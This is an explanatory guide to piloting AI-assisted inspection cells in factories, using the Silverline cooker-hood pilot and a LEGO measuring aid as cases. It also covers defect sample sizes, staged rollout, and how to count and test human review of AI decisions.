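The team should then add the failure to the FMEA and rescore the controls that missed it. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024), a radiotherapy team linked its incident reports to its FMEA for more than 15 months and found 16 failure modes that its original analysis had missed.

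## Piloting robots alongside inspectors

A robot can do part of the physical inspection of products such as cooker hoods and circuit boards. A cobot is a robot designed to share a workspace with people, so it can often stand beside an inspector without a safety fence. It may move a camera over the product along a set path, or test the product's functions while sensors record the response. Software separate from the robot arm assesses the images.

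The plant then has to control both the robot's movement and the quality decision, and controlling one does not control the other. Anyone nearby can halt the arm with an emergency stop, but that cannot bring back a defective hood that has already left the station. An inspector may have full authority to reject hoods but no authority over how fast the arm moves.

| | The robot's movement | The quality decision |
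| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical failure | The arm hits or traps someone | A defective product passes |
| Who gets hurt | The inspector | The customer |
| When people notice | Usually at once | Perhaps after the sale, or never |
| What prevents harm | Limits on speed and force; emergency stop | Holding the product until someone has judged it |
| Main rules | Robot safety standards and machinery law | Product rules and the plant's own SOPs |

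### Safety rules for the arm

In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published new editions of its two main safety standards for industrial robots. ISO 10218-1 covers the robot itself, and ISO 10218-2 covers the whole application, including the arm, tool, workpiece, program and surrounding equipment. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

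Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot". In the introduction to Part 2, ISO (2025) explains that a company can validate only an application as collaborative, because the risk depends on more than the robot. An arm carrying a padded camera may be harmless to bump into, but the same arm could cut someone if it held a sheet of glass. A plant that buys a cobot therefore has to assess the finished cell, and reassess it if the tool changes.

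The limits on physical contact first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. ISO has moved most of that specification's requirements into Part 2. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains how the limits work. They distinguish between clamping a body part, such as a hand caught against a workpiece, and pushing one that can move away. There are separate limits for pressure, which matters most with sharp edges, and for force, which matters most when a broad surface such as the arm makes contact. Every application also needs a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot to 250 mm per second or less.

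Part 2 does not cover hazards specific to hygienic uses or pharmaceutical processing, so a drug maker that wanted a cobot in an aseptic filling room would have to assess separately whether the arm sheds particles or disturbs the airflow.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. There is no transition period in which both apply, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, so a cobot cell that a supplier places on the market on 19 January has to meet the directive, while one placed on the market a day later has to meet the regulation.

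The date also affects what a supplier can prove by following the ISO standards. When the EU lists a standard as harmonised, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both new robot standards from 7 September 2026, but only under the old directive, and that list lapses on 20 January. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported in October that the Commission expected to publish a first list under the new regulation before the end of 2026. That list should include most of the same standards, with restrictions on some that do not cover new requirements, such as protecting safety functions from corrupted software or data. A plant ordering a cell for 2027 should ask the supplier which list it relies on.

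The regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements (Council of the EU, 2026) also moves machinery to a part of the Act where those requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need two separate conformity assessments, but that the practical effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

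Those rules will cover AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera that stops the arm when a hand comes near. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that they would not normally cover a camera that only looks for scratches, unless its failure could endanger people or property. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of a safety component if it uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, according to a European Parliament summary.

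Machinery law barely addresses whether an inspector can judge a product properly. The closest rule, an ergonomics requirement reproduced by Certifico, requires designers to avoid a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. Both could reduce an inspector's attention. But a robot cell can meet every rule on movement and still pass defective products.

### The Silverline cell

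Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, describe a pilot on a working assembly line at Silverline, a kitchen-appliance maker in Turkey. The pilot was part of AI-PRISM, an EU-funded research project. The cell inspects cooker hoods as follows:

1. A security camera tracks each hood on the conveyor. When a hood stays in front of the first cobot for more than three seconds, the inspection starts.
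2. The cobot moves a camera and a ring of lights over the glass and metal surfaces. An image model marks any region that looks defective.
3. The marked regions appear on the operator's screen, and an alarm sounds.
4. A second cobot runs functional tests, such as changing the motor speed, while a microphone records the sound. A separate device checks the electrical grounding and power consumption.
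5. The operator looks at the marked regions and can accept or reject the hood.

To protect the operator, the team limited the arm's speed, marked out separate zones for people and robots, and connected the emergency stops to a dedicated safety controller. Ünal and colleagues cite the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 and the old contact specification, so a plant starting now should check their safety design against the 2025 standards before copying it.

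| Measure | Before | With the cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check time per hood | 82 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Operators at the station | 3 | 1 |
| Resource efficiency | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of defect detection | Not reported | About 85% (the model) |
| Looking at the product | – | 82% less |
| Mental demand on operators | – | Lower (p = 0.005) |
| Operators' confidence in doing their job | 5.13 | 4.95 |
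| Technology readiness | 3.18 | 2.88 |

The time saving of about 25% beat the project's target of 10%. The labour saving is harder to work out. If all three operators used to work throughout each check, the labour per hood fell 75%, from 246 seconds to 61. But resource efficiency rose by only 17%, and the paper does not explain how the team calculated it.

Most of the model's errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it classified the backlit control panel icons as defects. Glare from the factory lights had also caused errors, so the team added lamps, fitted a polarising lens and retrained the model on new images. The arm could not reach some surfaces until engineers moved the camera platform and planned a new path. That problem could easily go unnoticed elsewhere, because the model raises no alarms for surfaces the camera never scans.

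Mental demand on the operators fell clearly, but the reductions in time pressure and in the questionnaire's performance score were not statistically significant. Technology readiness, a measure of attitude to new technology, was lower with the cell. In interviews, operators welcomed the reduced noise and physical effort, but several felt less engaged and were wary of delegating quality decisions to AI. The paper does not give the number of operators, and the small differences in confidence and readiness may be due to chance.

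### Who judges the hoods without an alarm

Ünal and colleagues write that the operator "retains authority over accept/reject decisions", which is accurate for hoods on which the model marks a region. If the model marks nothing, no alarm sounds, and a hood with a missed defect moves on unless the operator notices it. The model has in effect accepted that hood, so the cell relies largely on exception-only review for visual defects.

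Ünal and colleagues considered 85% accuracy good enough for the pilot because the operator checks every region the model marks. This check can catch false alarms but not defects the model misses. An operator might still notice a missed defect while looking at the hood for another reason, but that is less likely in the cell because the station now has one operator instead of three, and operators looked at the product 82% less. The paper describes the 82% as a drop in the number of looks in one place and in viewing time in another. The reduction was meant to reduce eye fatigue.

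How much this matters depends on the escape rate, which the paper does not report for the new cell or for the three operators who did the work before. Readers therefore cannot tell whether more or fewer defective hoods now leave the factory.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for the share of defects caught. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 hoods have a defect and the model judges 85% of the hoods correctly, which leaves 150 errors. These could be 145 false alarms and 5 missed defects, so the model would catch 90% of the defects. They could also be 100 false alarms and 50 missed defects, so it would catch none. In both cases most of the errors are false alarms, as at Silverline. Nothing suggests that the Silverline model was as bad as the second case, but the published figures do not rule it out.

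At the project's public demonstration in October 2025, the cell ran its whole sequence without manual intervention. This showed that the equipment worked, but it did not test whether an operator would catch the model's mistakes.

Exception-only review may still be sensible for many of these defects. A scratch on a hood is annoying but harmless, and looking for scratches all day is tiring. But cracked glass or faulty grounding could injure someone. The grounding check at least relies on a measured resistance, which is easier to verify than an image model's judgement. A plant that copies the cell should grade each kind of defect separately and have a person check every hood for dangerous defects that only a visual check would reveal. That would use up some of the 21 seconds saved.

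### A measuring aid designed with its workers

Quality workers at LEGO Group, whose job was to measure parts, helped decide what kind of tool they needed. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers visited the workplace, interviewed the workers and held workshops before anyone chose a technology. The workshops showed that nearly symmetrical parts were a main source of error, because it is hard to tell which way round they are and so where to measure them.

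The researchers demonstrated augmented-reality glasses, projections and ordinary displays. The workers rejected the glasses, and after some experiments the team built a display into the tabletop. A later version needed only a phone or tablet camera on a stand. When a worker puts a part on the table, an image model recognises the part and its orientation, and arrows show where to measure.

This leaves more of the decision with the worker than the Silverline cell does. If the worker does nothing, no part is measured and none passes by default. The model also replaces little existing skill, since nobody could learn to distinguish thousands of nearly identical parts. It mainly saves workers from checking manuals or asking a supervisor.

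The project is weaker evidence on whether participation improves quality. Elmqvist and colleagues advocate this way of designing AI, but they report no before-and-after error rates. Nobody evaluated the tool over a long period. The researchers chose the AI methods on their own, and they had trouble getting access to workers because the factory was short of staff. The project does show that workers can change a design substantially when researchers ask them early enough.

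Inspectors could contribute to a cobot pilot in a similar way. They know which defects come in clusters, which surfaces are hard to see and which harmless features look like faults. They should also help decide what the screen shows and when a person has to look at an unmarked product. Management should tell them beforehand what will happen to their jobs, because inspectors who expect the cell to replace colleagues have little reason to help make it work.

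### How many defects a pilot needs

A pilot can miss a serious weakness simply because it includes too few defects. Suppose the model's true miss rate is *p* and the plant tests it on *n* independent defects. The chance that the model catches all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

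With no misses in 30 test defects, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. To show that it is under 1%, the plant needs 300 defects and no misses. The same claim requires 473 defects if the model misses one and 628 if it misses two. The plant should choose the number of test defects before the test starts, because adding defects until the result looks good makes the upper limit on the miss rate unreliable.

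The *n* in this rule counts defects, not products. If 2% of hoods are defective, 300 ordinary hoods contain about 6 defects, and even if all 6 are caught, the miss rate could still be 39%. A plant that makes 400 such hoods a day would need about 38 working days to produce 300 defects. It can save time by keeping rejected hoods for the test, but somebody noticed all of those defects, so a test that used only them would be too easy. The plant should also include defects that inspectors missed and customers reported.

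The defects also have to be independent, and none of them should have been in the training data. Three hundred photographs of ten scratched hoods are closer to ten defects than to 300. The test also needs enough defects of each type. If only 10 of the 300 are cracks, a model that catches all 10 could still miss 26% of cracks in use, however well it does on scratches.

### Running the pilot in stages

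No standard prescribes the stages below. Each stage gives plant staff a chance to find problems before the AI gains more influence over what customers receive.

| Stage | What happens | When to move on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human baseline | Inspectors work as usual, with known defects among the products | The plant knows how many defects they catch and how long a check takes |
| Silent running | The cobot scans and the model records its verdicts, but nobody at the station sees them | The model works in factory conditions with a manageable number of false alarms |
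| Parallel running | Inspector and model both judge every product, and the system records both verdicts | The plant knows which defects each of them misses |
| Limited live use | The new arrangement runs on one product and one shift, with extra checks | The extra checks reveal no rise in escapes |
| Decision | The quality unit extends the cell, changes its role or stops it | – |

The plant measures the baseline first because it cannot do so fairly once inspectors are used to the AI. Before the hoods ship, a colleague has to remove any test hood the inspectors miss. Suppose the inspectors catch 270 of 300 known defects, or 90%.

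During silent running the AI's verdicts have no effect, but the arm still moves, so the safety assessment has to be complete before this stage begins. The logs show how much work the false alarms would create. If the model wrongly marked 15% of 400 hoods a day, someone would have to look at 60 of them, which would take half an hour at 30 seconds each.

In parallel running, the inspector records a verdict before seeing the model's. Either verdict can hold a hood, and a second inspector settles disagreements. The results for 300 new test defects might look like this:

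| | Model marked the defect | Model missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector rejected the hood | 255 | 15 |
| Inspector passed the hood | 24 | 6 |

The inspector missed 30 defects and the model missed 21, but this difference does not show that the model is better. Of the 39 defects that only one of them caught, the model caught 24 and the inspector caught 15. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

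The plant learns more by comparing two ways of working. If inspectors stop looking at unmarked hoods, at least 21 defects escape, including 15 that an inspector would have caught. If they keep looking at every hood and either verdict is enough to reject it, 6 escape. The plant can then decide whether catching those 15 defects is worth the inspectors' time. It could not make this comparison from the model's accuracy or from records that contain only the final verdict.

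Limited live use should start where the model did best. At Silverline, that would have meant leaving out white hoods at first. The plant should keep its usual number of inspectors during this stage so that one of them can recheck some unmarked hoods slowly and thoroughly. Rechecking 50 a day for 30 working days covers 1,500 hoods. If none has a defect, the 3/*n* rule puts the share of defective hoods among those the cell passes below about 0.2%. The inspectors in this example let through roughly the same share, since they missed 10% of the defects and 2% of hoods had one. If the recheck finds defects, the plant needs a larger sample before it can say the cell is no worse than the inspectors.

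The quality unit should set the criteria for the final decision before the pilot begins, and people who built the cell should not make that decision. The Silverline pilot had four formal indicators: mental workload, performance and job satisfaction, resource efficiency, and check time. None of them measured escapes, so the pilot could meet its economic targets without anyone knowing whether inspection had improved or worsened. A plant should add a maximum escape rate for each kind of defect, and stop live use immediately if a dangerous defect gets through.

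If the plant stops the pilot because the model misses too many defects to work by exception, the cobot may still be useful as a second reader while inspectors check every hood. A decision to extend should cover only what the pilot tested, so white hoods would go back to silent running. If the plant later wants one operator at the station instead of three, it should also repeat the parallel test with one operator, because that person will have less time for each hood and nobody nearby to notice a mistake.

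## Measuring the share of critical decisions with a human in the loop

Managers, customers and auditors may all want a single figure for how much control people still have. The obvious candidate is coverage, the share of critical AI-assisted decisions in which a person acted before the decision took effect:

coverage = (critical AI-assisted decisions in which a person acted before they took effect) ÷ (all critical AI-assisted decisions)

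A plant can count both the numerator and the denominator of this share in several ways, so the example plant could report 100%, 59% or 14.2% from the same month's records.

### What to count

Coverage depends most on whether the measure includes the cases that AI clears. The example plant's software closes 210 complaints and clears 1,900 microbial plates a month without a person. If the plant counts only the cases sent to a person, coverage is 350 out of 350, or 100%. It would stay at 100% if an engineer relaxed the threshold so that only 50 plates reached the staff, because they would still review all 50. The Silverline cell would also score 100% if it counted only the hoods its model marked. Clearances have to count because each one is a decision to accept something, and an accepted defect can reach a customer.

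The plant also has to define what counts as one decision. Suppose it adds an AI camera that inspects 10,000 vials in each of its 40 monthly batches. If each vial is a decision, coverage falls from 14.2% to 0.09%. If each batch is one decision and a manager signs the inspection result, coverage rises to 15.6%. The sensible unit is the smallest item the AI output can pass or reject. Each vial therefore counts as a decision if the camera ejects single vials, even if coverage then looks very low, and each batch counts as one if a model passes or fails whole batches.

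Signing cases in bulk raises a similar problem. If a microbiologist signed four weekly lists covering all 1,900 cleared plates, the plant could count 1,900 extra reviews and report 91.5%, or count four and report 14.4%. A signature should count for a case only if the signer looked at the evidence for that case. If the microbiologist looked only at the lists, the four signatures add no reviews and coverage stays at 14.2%.

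A person acts on a case only by recording a decision about it, so a chance to intervene doesn't count. If the software waits an hour for objections before closing a complaint, and nobody opens the complaint, the plant should count it as closed by AI alone.

A decision takes effect when the plant first relies on it, for example when the laboratory enters a plate's result in the record for the filling room. Later audits do not count towards coverage but are still worth reporting separately. If a microbiologist rereads 100 of the cleared plates while their results are still provisional, those 100 count, and coverage rises to 18.3%.

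Decisions waiting for a reviewer have not taken effect, so they belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The plant should report them separately as a backlog, because coverage of deviations could be 100% while 60 deviations are still unclassified.

### One month at the example plant

The table compares three ways of calculating coverage from the plant's register. The last column shows what would happen if the plant sent all 300 complaints to a person.

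| Method | Now | If a person handles every complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only cases sent to a person | 350/350 = 100% | 560/560 = 100% |
| Average the coverage of the four decision types | (100 + 100 + 30 + 5)/4 = 59% | (100 + 100 + 100 + 5)/4 = 76% |
| Count every decision | 350/2,460 = 14.2% | 560/2,460 = 22.8% |

Unlike the first method, the average detects the change, but it also depends on how the plant divides its work into types. If the plant listed domestic and export releases as two types, the average would rise from 59% to 67% with no change in who reviews what.

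Of the three methods, only counting every decision follows the definition. But plates make up 81% of the total, so the figure mostly describes plates. If people at the plant stopped reviewing batch releases, which would be dangerous and illegal in the US, coverage would fall only from 14.2% to 12.6%. Having someone read 40 more plates would restore it.

The plant should therefore report each type of decision separately, with the number of decisions and the harm a wrong one could do. It may also need to divide a type by severity. Suppose 20 of the 300 complaints mention an injury or infection, and the software closed 3 of those. Coverage is then 85% for the serious complaints and 26% for the others. The overall figure of 30% doesn't show that three of the complaints most in need of human review were closed without it.

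Weighting each decision by a severity score would give a single figure again, but that figure would have the same flaw as the risk priority number.

### Qualified coverage

Coverage counts every review in full, even when the reviewer signs 200 reports an hour. The law firm DLA Piper describes workflows in which a person is "in the loop" on paper but has limited time, information and practical authority. Qualified coverage is meant to exclude such reviews. It uses the same denominator but counts only reviews that met conditions the plant set in advance.

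For the example plant, these could be:

- the reviewer held a current qualification for this tool and version
- the reviewer opened every record the SOP lists before deciding
- the reviewer could change the outcome without a manager's permission
- the reviewer handled no more cases that day than the SOP allows

A review has to meet every condition, since a qualified person who never opened the pressure log is no better able to judge the case than an unqualified one. The last condition limits workload instead of setting a minimum time per case because a reviewer can meet a minimum just by leaving the screen open.

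The conditions can be stricter for some decisions than for others. In a self-assessment checklist for EU institutions, EDPS (2026) recommends more formal oversight where automated decisions pose a high risk to people and allows lighter approaches where the risk is lower. A plant could require four records for a deviation but only the image and the sampling location for a plate.

Suppose the reviews met the conditions in 40 releases, 72 deviations, 81 complaints and 95 plates:

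| Decision | Coverage | Qualified coverage | What a wrong decision could lead to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch release | 40/40 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% | Patients receive an unsafe drug |
| Deviation classification | 120/120 = 100% | 72/120 = 60% | A serious fault continues and affects more batches |
| Complaint triage | 90/300 = 30% | 81/300 = 27% | Patients keep using a harmful product |
| Microbial plate reading | 100/2,000 = 5% | 95/2,000 = 4.8% | Staff keep filling vials in a contaminated room |
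| All | 350/2,460 = 14.2% | 288/2,460 = 11.7% | – |

Of the 62 reviews that failed the conditions, 48 were for deviations, so two in five deviations were signed off without a review that met the conditions. This is easy to miss in the total, which falls by only 2.5 percentage points.

Understaffing could easily produce that result. One reviewer with 30 free hours a month can complete 72 reviews of 25 minutes each. If the second reviewer were away all month and someone signed the other 48 without opening the evidence, ordinary coverage would still be 100%.

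Qualified coverage shows that a reviewer was in a position to catch an error. Whether reviewers actually find errors needs a separate test.

### Getting the numbers from the logs

A plant should start from the log of AI outputs, because the list of reviews contains only the cases that reached a person. For each month, an analyst can then:

1. List every case in which an AI output took effect, with its time and model version. If the tool ran several times on one case, the case counts once.
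2. Find the matching review by case number, and check that a person made it and not a script running under someone's name.
3. Take the time of effect from the system that carried out the decision, such as the one that closed the complaint.
4. Count the case as covered if the review came first.
5. Check the covered cases against the conditions for qualified coverage.

The systems' clocks have to agree. If the complaint system's clock runs ten minutes fast, a review done five minutes after a complaint closed can look as if it came before the closure.

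The log of AI outputs can also be incomplete, so the analyst should compare it with a count that does not come from the AI tool. If the laboratory incubated 2,050 plates and read none of them without AI, but the tool logged only 2,000, somebody has to find out what happened to the other 50.

Plants should count a case with a missing review record as not covered. Suppose the review records for 12 of the 120 deviations are missing. Counting those 12 as not covered gives 90%. Leaving them out gives 108 out of 108, or 100%, which would let a plant improve its figure by losing records. If the plant has good reason to think the reviews took place, it can report a range of 90% to 100% and explain the gap.

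A complete log can still contain false entries, so someone outside the review team should check a sample by hand. The auditor could check all 40 releases, because there are so few, and a random sample of each of the other types. For each case, the auditor checks whether the named reviewer was at work at the time, whether the linked records belong to the right batch, and whether the written reason fits the evidence. If 60 randomly chosen reviews contain no false entries, the true share of false entries is probably below about 5%. If 6 of the 60 did not meet the conditions, and the same share applies to all 288 reviews counted as qualified, then about 259 of them actually qualified.

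The sample should also include some cases recorded as having no AI involvement. Checking them can reveal an AI tool that nobody entered in the register. Coverage cannot reveal such a tool, because the tool's decisions are missing from the denominator.

New logging standards may eventually make this work easier. CEN-CENELEC's *AI system logging* (2025), a draft international standard, sets out a common way to record events in AI systems so that people can monitor and audit those systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard, includes events that help the organisation using a system to monitor it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it also covers records of the people involved in review. Neither standard was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Until they are, a plant buying a tool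 should specify in the contract which events the tool will log.

### When 100% is the right target

The EU AI Act in effect sets a 100% target for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions to the two-person rule in areas such as policing and border control. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has a clause on technically preventing the use of unreviewed identifications. Blocking them in software is the best way to reach 100%, because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering the rule.

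In a factory, a 100% target makes sense when the law requires a person's review or when the cases are few, serious and hard to undo. Batch releases and deviations at the example plant meet these conditions. The target also makes sense for a new tool that the plant has not yet tested well. For these decisions, it should apply to qualified coverage, since ordinary coverage of deviations is already 100%.

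The same target can do harm when the number of decisions is large. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, notes in a guide to the AI Act that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Suppose the example plant's microbiologists spend 6 minutes on each of the 100 doubtful plates, or 10 hours a month. If management demanded that they read all 2,000 plates in the same 10 hours, coverage would rise from 5% to 100%, but the time for each plate would fall to 18 seconds.

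Microbiologists could well find fewer contaminated plates if they had to review every plate. Say that 20 of the doubtful plates and 2 of the plates that AI clears are contaminated, and that microbiologists recognise 95% of contaminated plates in 6 minutes but only 60% in 18 seconds. They now spend 6 minutes on each doubtful plate and find 19 contaminated ones. If they reviewed every plate for 18 seconds, they would find about 13. Spending 6 minutes on every plate would take 200 hours a month. These rates are invented, but any coverage target gives equal credit for every case, so it moves attention from the doubtful cases to the easy ones.

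AESIA's guide also advises that the less people can oversee a system, the stricter the other checks and governance need to be. For the plates, the plant could therefore set targets for testing the model and for the monthly audit, and report coverage without a target.

### How a target changes the count

The easiest way to raise coverage is to regrade decisions as not critical. Regrading the plates alone would raise the example plant's figure to 54%. If the plant regraded complaints as well, only releases and deviations would remain, and coverage would be 160 out of 160, or 100%.

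One safeguard is the quality unit's approval of every grade. Another is to publish the number of critical decisions beside the percentage, since readers are likely to notice a fall from 2,460 to 160. After any regrading, the plant should also calculate coverage under the old grades for at least a year, so that readers can tell whether coverage changed because of how much people reviewed or because "critical" was redefined.

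Managers can also meet a target without regrading anything:

- **Choosing easy cases.** A plate with no growth takes seconds to confirm and counts as much as a complaint about an infection. Separate targets for each type remove most of this incentive.
- **Merging decisions.** If the plant redefined a day's plates as one decision, a single signature could cover all of them. The register should fix the unit, and the quality unit should approve any change to it.
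- **Opening records without reading them.** Once reviewers know that the software checks whether they opened the pressure log, they can click on it and move on. The hand-checked sample may catch some of this, but not all.

The last problem gets worse when pay or promotion depends on the figure. It seems wiser to use qualified coverage to decide where the plant needs more reviewers, and not to rank the reviewers it has.

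### What Industry 5.0 indicators and published standards measure

A company will find little data for comparing its coverage with that of other companies. *A Shift Toward Industry 5.0* (2026), part of the EU-funded project PROSPECTS 5.0, provides the most detailed recent set of Industry 5.0 indicators. Researchers held workshops with 77 people from 14 companies in 2024, asked which of 33 draft indicators each company measured, and then revised the set. Ten of the final indicators concern human-centricity, but none measures the share of AI-assisted decisions that a person reviews.

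The closest indicator is technology adoption for human–machine collaboration, which combines the technologies a company uses, the training workers receive on them, and whether workers find them usable and helpful. As with qualified coverage, all the parts have to be present together. However, a plant could do well on all three even if its AI cleared every plate with no human involved. Despite its name, "representation in decision-making roles" is a less close match, because it concerns how far a company involves diverse employees in governance and improvement work.

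The draft set had no indicator for this kind of collaboration. The researchers added one because participants said that companies often introduce AI and other digital tools without assessing how they affect workers' autonomy and skills. The companies mostly measured accidents, health, ergonomics, staff turnover, satisfaction and training. Fourteen companies are too few to represent industry, and those that volunteered were probably more interested in the subject than most.

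The project gives no overall score because it does not assume that accident counts and workers' opinions can share a scale. By contrast, *Enhancing worker-centred digitalisation in industrial environments* (Abril-Jiménez, Carvajal-Flores and colleagues, 2024) found no widely accepted performance measures for human-centred digitalisation and proposed combined, normalised indicators so that different kinds of company could compare themselves. That aim is reasonable, but separate figures are more useful for coverage, as the example plant's 14.2% shows.

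Other studies measure something broader than the share of critical decisions with a human in the loop. *Industry 5.0*, a survey of manufacturers in northern Portugal, asked about awareness and readiness. Of about 200 organisations approached, 32 responded, and only 28% of respondents were familiar with the concept. Petre (2026), in *The Performance of EU Member States in Terms of Industry 5.0*, built an index that compares whole countries.

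Lantu and Lestari claim that human-in-the-loop systems account for 42% of manufacturing operations. This is the closest available figure to the share of critical decisions with a human in the loop, but it doesn't count decisions, and their paper describes its workforce figures as a projection from research trends. In the same projection for 2025, people make up 40% and automation 60%, which already adds up to 100%, so the 42% must overlap with one or both. The figure is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for a company.

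No published standard appears to define coverage either. The ISO/IEC (2024) technical specification on the controllability of AI systems deals with a system's states and the transitions between them. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft with comments due by 16 February 2026, would extend that specification with guidance on human control and monitoring.

The draft European standard on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents lists retrospective review, overload of the people in charge and testing for automation bias, but has no heading for the share of decisions that people review. A company that reports this share therefore has to publish its own counting rules with the figure, including what counts as one decision, how it treats AI clearances and which decisions it considers critical.

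## Testing whether human review works

Coverage counts reviews but doesn't show whether the reviewers found any errors. EDPS (2025) warns that just including a person is unlikely to stop an automated system from producing wrong or harmful outcomes. The coverage figure may still reassure people. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of oversight, describes strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, and warns that this can happen even if the human improves nothing.

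There is no standard test of whether human review works, and Langer and colleagues note that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective. A plant therefore needs several measures besides coverage. One is whether reviewers find seeded errors, which are known errors that the plant places among real or simulated cases.

| Measure | Formula | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | Outputs overruled ÷ outputs reviewed | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the AI |
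| Share of overrides that were right | Overrides that an independent expert upholds ÷ all overrides | Whether the disagreements improve decisions |
| Review time | Time from opening a case to saving the decision | Whether reviewers had time to look |
| Evidence opened | Reviews with every required record opened ÷ all reviews | Whether reviewers had the facts in front of them |
| Agreement between reviewers | Cases two people decide alike ÷ cases both decide | Whether different people apply the criteria in the same way |
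| Catch rate | Seeded errors corrected ÷ seeded errors shown | How often reviewers find a known error |

Only the catch rate tests directly whether reviewers find errors, and it has problems of its own.

### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch an AI's errors. Suppose reviewers overrule 20 of 1,000 outputs. The AI may have made 20 errors, and reviewers caught them all. It may also have made 100 errors, of which reviewers caught 20 and missed 80. The AI could even have been right every time, in which case all 20 overrides are mistakes.

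If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers overrule a share *c* of its wrong outputs and *f* of its right ones, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The plant observes only the left-hand side, and many combinations of *e*, *c* and *f* produce the same result.

A rejection rate of zero is just as ambiguous. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles, Worledge and colleagues found that the court had rejected none, although 6 had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court staff were checking creditors' claims without AI, but a zero rate in reviews of AI output could likewise mean either that there were no defects or that reviewers missed them.

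A change in the rate is a reason to investigate. The consultant Brice Dreamer told O'Connell in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* that a correction rate that falls to zero may reflect better performance or reviewers who have stopped checking. A zero may also occur by chance. With 120 deviations a month and an override rate of 2%, about one month in eleven would have no overrides.

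The share of overrides that were right depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the example plant's classifier is wrong on 8 of 120 deviations, and reviewers overrule 80% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. That gives about 12 overrides, of which 53% are right. If a new version of the classifier is wrong on only 1% of deviations, the share falls to 14% even though the reviewers are as good as before. A reviewer can also score 100% by overruling only glaring errors and accepting all other outputs.

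The measure works better for comparing people who review the same cases. About a quarter of the Siemens inspectors' overrides were right with the score alone, compared with nearly two-thirds with the heatmap.

To calculate the share, an expert has to classify each case from the original evidence, without knowing which class came from the AI. The expert should also reread some of the outputs that reviewers accepted, because any missed errors are among them. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate and calls for samples that include different kinds of outcome.

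### Time, opened records and agreement

A review may be fast because the reviewer is careless, skilled, or using a good tool. Law students with AI assistance were about a quarter faster than those without it, and more accurate.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a mathematical model in which review time alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is fast for a good reason or a bad one. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair, and 600 to deal with if the reviewer misses it. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the best policy is to check each output for about 12 minutes, after which about 0.85% of outputs still contain an error. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, less than a minute of checking is enough to keep that share the same. But a reviewer who wrongly believes that the AI has improved also checks for less than a minute, and then 8.5% of outputs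 still contain an error.

Lijo tested the prediction about misplaced trust by having an AI reviewer check figures in company briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and the share of briefs sent out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. This supports the model's logic but is not direct evidence about people.

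Average review times can also hide cases that nobody properly reviewed. In the month when the example plant's second reviewer was away, 72 deviations got a full 25-minute review and someone signed the other 48 without opening the evidence. The median was still 25 minutes because more than half the reviews took that long. The plant should report the share of reviews below a minimum, such as 10 minutes, and reread some of those cases before judging anyone.

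Checking whether reviewers opened the evidence would have exposed those 48 signatures, but reviewers can open a record without reading it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so an inspector with the right picture on screen may search only part of it. The plant could ask reviewers to enter a fact from the record, such as the lowest pressure reading, though this proves only that they found that fact.

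Agreement between reviewers needs a correction for chance, because two people who call nearly everything minor will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa makes that correction:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each person assigned the classes at random but used each class as often as they actually did. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5 of 100 deviations as serious, but never the same ones. They agree on 90 cases, yet κ is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. In practice, law students who labelled court cases for Worledge and colleagues agreed 92% of the time on one requirement, but κ was only 0.50.

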